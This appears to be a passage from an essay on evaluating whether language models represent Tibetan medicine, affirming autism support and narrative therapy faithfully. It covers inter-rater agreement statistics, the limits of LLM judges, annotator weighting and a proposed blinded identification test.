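Anyone who reads the leaflet and the summary can confirm that an option is missing. Assessing the background conditions and the alternative requires a value judgement. A clinician who thinks eye-contact training helps children may see no injustice to reproduce, and may prefer a summary limited to the options with more trials behind them. If the missing option were facilitated communication, the omission would look the same, but few people would call it erasure. The definition therefore shows what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle the dispute.

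One summary is enough to make the case here because the leaflet determines what the summary should reflect. When a parent asks an open question, there is no source text to compare the answer with, so someone has to decide what a good answer should draw on. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often look for a pattern across many outputs instead, and rarely say what a better output would be.

The definition also covers fallback, since incorrect information can de-emphasise something too. For example, a summary could list all four options but say that affirming support "gently builds eye contact", and a judge could easily miss the error.

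### How well Tibetan physicians agree

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's scores by having three experts in Tibetan medicine score 882 of the written answers on the same five qualities, including fidelity to Tibetan reasoning. The researchers then measured agreement in two ways.

Spearman's correlation compares the order in which two judges rank the answers. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is

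ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the gap between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers.

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the scores themselves:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Disagreement here is the squared gap between two scores, so large gaps count for much more than small ones. If one expert always scores answers 20 points lower than a colleague, their scores will have a perfect correlation but a lower kappa.

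| Quality | Experts with one another, ρ | GPT-5.4 with expert consensus, ρ | Experts with one another, κ | GPT-5.4 with expert consensus, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.484 | 0.451 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Fidelity to Tibetan reasoning | 0.420 | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| Completeness | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| Quality of the Tibetan | 0.305 | 0.268 | 0.207 | 0.182 |

The experts agreed about fidelity roughly as much as about accuracy, so fidelity isn't an unusually vague idea. But agreement wasn't high on either. A correlation of 0.42 means that one expert's ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in another's (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

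GPT-5.4 appears to be almost as good as an expert, but the comparison flatters it. The researchers compared each expert with another individual, and GPT-5.4 with the consensus of all three. A consensus is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the consensus is an average and the experts are equally reliable, a fourth expert would correlate with it at about

0.42 ÷ √[(1 + 2 × 0.42) ÷ 3] = 0.54.

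GPT-5.4's 0.35 is well below that. It seems to equal the experts on completeness, but a fourth expert would reach about 0.47. GPT-5.4's scores can support broad comparisons between models, which is how Zhang and colleagues use them, but they are a poor substitute for a Tibetan physician's judgment of a particular answer.

A larger panel would help if the experts' disagreements are mostly accidental errors. On the same assumptions, the average scores of two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.69, and those of two panels of six at about 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Tibetan medicine varies between regions and lineages. If two physicians disagree because their teachers did, averaging their scores gives a number that represents neither tradition.

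Three Tibetan physicians and two experts in Chinese medicine or biomedicine reviewed the multiple-choice questions. Four of the five had to agree on an answer, so a question was dropped if both outsiders chose wrongly, even if all three Tibetan physicians agreed. This rule may have removed some of the questions on which Tibetan medicine differs most from what outsiders expect.

### When two language models agree

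Gupta and Buryi measured agreement between NDBench's two LLM judges with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Gupta and Buryi decided in advance to rely only on measures for which alpha reached 0.67.

The judges largely agreed on advice to mask, with an alpha of 0.81 (0.84 elsewhere in the paper). But they agreed no better than chance on pathologization, which means treating someone's way of thinking as an illness and is the measure closest to the deficit model. Its alpha was 0.01.

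The judges may still have agreed on most answers. Both gave scores close to zero almost everywhere, and alpha can be low despite high agreement when a problem is rare. If each judge flagged six of the 576 outputs, and never the same one, they would agree on 98% of the outputs, but alpha would be about −0.01.

Gupta and Buryi suggest that the scores are low because these models seldom pathologize users. They may be right, but judges who don't recognize pathologizing language would also give low scores, and no neurodivergent person rated the outputs.

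The high alpha for masking also needs careful interpretation, because alpha measures whether judges agree, and two judges can make the same mistake. Both might catch advice to "act normal" but miss the sticker plan for the lunch hall, which contains no such phrase.

### Models that react to words

Human judges don't agree very well about ableism either. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit. Nine students labelled them as ableist or not, with three students judging each sentence. A sentence counted as ableist if it devalued disabled people, often by assuming that they need fixing. The students' agreement averaged 0.25 on Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two judges.

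Four language models did much worse. Their agreement with the students averaged 0.09 on Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two judges. Yet two of the models, Gemma 2 and Mistral, agreed with each other at 0.34, so a researcher who used one to check the other would have got a misleadingly good result.

The models often flagged harmless sentences because of a word in them. One post said that the charity Autism Speaks regards autistic people as broken, and rejected that view. Every student labelled the post as not ableist, but the models labelled it as anti-autistic. In a sample of sentences on which the students were unanimous, Llama 3 flagged 42 as ableist that no student had, and 29 of those came from discussions within the community.

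*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) compared the reasons people and models gave for judging whether language was anti-autistic. People considered who was speaking and why, while models mostly matched keywords. The models flagged "aspie" even when autistic people used it about themselves, but accepted sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness. Giving them 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic did not change this.

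Judges with this tendency would give NDBench's answers low scores for pathologization whether or not those scores were accurate. The models in these studies were small, though, and NDBench's judges may well be better. *AUTALIC* also shows that training can help. After Rizvi and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the students' labels, its detection score rose from 0.43 to 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 1. A model can evidently learn to reproduce a particular group's judgements, which makes the choice of group more important.

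### Giving more weight to people close to the community

A majority vote treats every judge alike. In *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2026), people with more autistic traits and less bias against autistic people count for more. Nine annotators completed a questionnaire on autistic traits, a scale of explicit acceptance of autistic people, and a reaction-time test of implicit bias. The researchers put each result on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the three to get a trust score. They then divided each person's score by their team's average to get a weight, W. A sentence's label is the weighted average of its annotators' votes,

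ŷ = ΣWᵢyᵢ / ΣWᵢ,

where y is 1 for "ableist" and 0 for "not ableist". Anything above 0.5 counts as ableist.

One objection is that selecting judges for their acceptance of autistic people guarantees the desired result. Such judges will presumably find more ableism, and models will then look worse for missing it.

The weights themselves accounted for very little of this. Across 56 combinations of model and prompt, they lowered the models' agreement with the human standard by an average of 0.012. They could hardly have had a larger effect, because they ranged only from 0.88 to 1.17. In a team of three, even the two lightest votes add up to 1.76, more than the heaviest vote, so the weights could not overturn a two-to-one majority. They could matter only when a label was missing or was something other than yes or no.

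The direction of the effect depended on how annotators were weighted. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference. Weighting by explicit acceptance made the standard slightly more lenient, since the most accepting annotators labelled fewer sentences as ableist. Only weighting by the test of implicit bias made the standard stricter. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same under every scheme.

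The argument for the combined score is still somewhat circular. Rizvi and colleagues defend the score partly by pointing out that it produced a stricter standard than autistic traits alone, but a stricter standard is better only if the extra sentences it catches really are ableist.

The students' training probably mattered more than any weighting. Before labelling anything for *AUTALIC*, they attended a session that linked the medical model of autism to Nazi eugenics and introduced neurodiversity as an alternative. Those who finished labelling soon afterwards agreed more with the other annotators. Rizvi and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the session was important, but it also means that some of the agreement reflected what the session had taught the annotators.

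Whether this is a fault depends on what the judges have to decide. To judge whether a support plan is neurodiversity-affirming, they have to know what the approach requires, so teaching it to them qualifies them rather than biasing them. But a panel chosen for its affirming attitudes can't fairly decide whether the plan is good for the child, because its members have largely answered that question already.

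The label "ableist" mixes these questions because it both classifies a sentence and condemns it. Researchers could ask a narrower question, such as "Does this plan reward the child for looking less autistic?" A behaviour analyst and an affirming practitioner could both say yes, even if the analyst sees that as the point of the plan and the practitioner sees it as a reason to reject it.

### When practitioners or community members disagree

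Three of the nine annotators scored in the autistic range on the traits questionnaire. They gave the same label to 73.9% of sentences, but most sentences were not ableist, so random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 67% agreement. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.21. None of the three could have spoken for the other two, let alone for autistic people in general.

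Other research on offensive language reaches similar conclusions. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing members of a group with outsiders hides differences among members, particularly over slurs that some of them have reclaimed. Group membership still matters, however. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic, so researchers can't apply a single correction to outsiders' ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) notes that demographic details poorly predict how an individual will label something, and proposes drawing out people's relevant experiences before they start labeling.

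Judges may agree more about a whole than about its parts. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 110 people read short stories and marked the sentences they considered ableist. They generally agreed little on which ones were. But in five of the study's seven surveys, more than half of the participants thought the story as a whole contained ableism. Narrative therapists might likewise disagree about a single question in a session but agree that the session had turned into cognitive therapy.

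How often practitioners accept each other's replies can also set the standard. Researchers could mix a model's replies with replies from practising narrative therapists and ask a panel of practitioners which ones they would accept from a colleague. If the panel accepts 80% of the therapists' replies, a model that reaches 78% is about as faithful as the standard requires, while one that reaches 40% falls well short. If the panel divides by lineage or training, the researchers should report each group's results separately. They should also publish each judge's labels, as Rizvi and colleagues did, so that others can check whether a conclusion depends on one or two judges.

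Autism support needs a second panel, made up of autistic people. Affirming practitioners can judge whether a plan follows their method, but autistic people are better placed to judge whether an autistic child might later be glad of its goals. The two panels may disagree.

### Removing the vocabulary

Asking practitioners for a fidelity score leaves room for their loyalties and for the effect of familiar words. A blinded identification test would leave less. It might compare narrative, cognitive, psychodynamic and solution-focused therapy:

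1. Practitioners of each therapy reply to the same set of client messages. A model replies to the same messages four times, once under an instruction to practise each therapy.
2. An editor removes each school's technical terms from all the replies, and brings them to a similar length and style so that nobody can pick out the model's.
3. Practitioners from all four schools read the replies in random order, without knowing who wrote them or under what instruction, and name the therapy.

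If the replies are split equally among the four therapies, guessing gives 25% correct on average, even if a judge says "cognitive" whenever she is unsure. With 100 replies, each read by one judge, guessing would produce 33 or more correct answers less than 5% of the time.

Beating chance is a low bar, so the practitioners' replies provide the real comparison. The table gives invented results for the narrative replies.

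| Who wrote the narrative replies | Identified with original wording | Identified with vocabulary removed | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative therapists | 90% | 75% | No clear pattern |
| A faithful model | 90% | 75% | No clear pattern |
| A model that falls back on cognitive therapy | 90% | 15% | Cognitive |
| A model that gives generic advice | 90% | 25% | No clear pattern |

This test is less open to the objection about built-in answers than a fidelity score is. The right answer is the therapy the writer set out to practise, which the researchers know in advance. A narrative therapist who dislikes chatbots can't mark the model down, because she doesn't know which replies are the model's. Rival schools also take part, so the result doesn't depend only on people with a stake in narrative therapy.

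The editing is the difficult part. The editor can cut "unique outcome", White and Epston's term for a time when the problem had less influence, without losing much. But the question "What has Failure done to your friendships?" is itself a technique, and rewriting it as "How has feeling like a failure affected your friendships?" removes some of the therapy. So the editor should cut jargon and leave the structure of the questions alone. If judges can't identify the human therapists' replies after editing, either the editor has cut too much or a single reply is too short to show the approach. Longer extracts might solve the second problem.

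Autism support would be easier to edit, because removing words such as "deficits" and "valid differences" wouldn't change what the child is meant to do under a plan. Tibetan medicine would be the hardest, because a diagnosis of disturbed wind means little without the word "wind". But TreeProbe's experts rewrote patients' cases without Tibetan terms, so judges could perhaps work from the recommended treatment and the reasons for it.

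A caricature could also pass this test. If a model asked about Failure's influence in every reply, judges would easily recognize narrative therapy. After naming the therapy, they should therefore also say whether they would accept the reply from a colleague.
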